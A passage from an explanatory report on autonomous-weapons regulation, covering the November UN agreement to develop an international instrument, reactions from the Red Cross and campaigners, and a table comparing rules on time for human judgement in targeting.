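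On 21 November those parties agreed to spend two years preparing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text uses "develop" because some delegations refused the word "negotiate". The experts doing the work will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. Campaigners quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

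| Rule or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Time for human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text, with an update overdue | No minimum; limits how long an attack may last |
| US targeting doctrine | Revised in April, unpublished | No minimum reported; expects a faster tempo |
| British requirement that people choose targets | Officials considering its removal | No minimum reported |
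| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Two years of work agreed | Nothing yet |
| ARI's proposal | Not adopted | Five seconds, with exemptions and waivers |

The Geneva mandate covers autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so software such as Maven, which only recommends targets, probably falls outside both. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty that covers decision support, but they doubt that governments will agree on one soon. As a second-best option, they suggest that each state write the requirements into its own military manuals, which it could do without waiting for the other 127 states.
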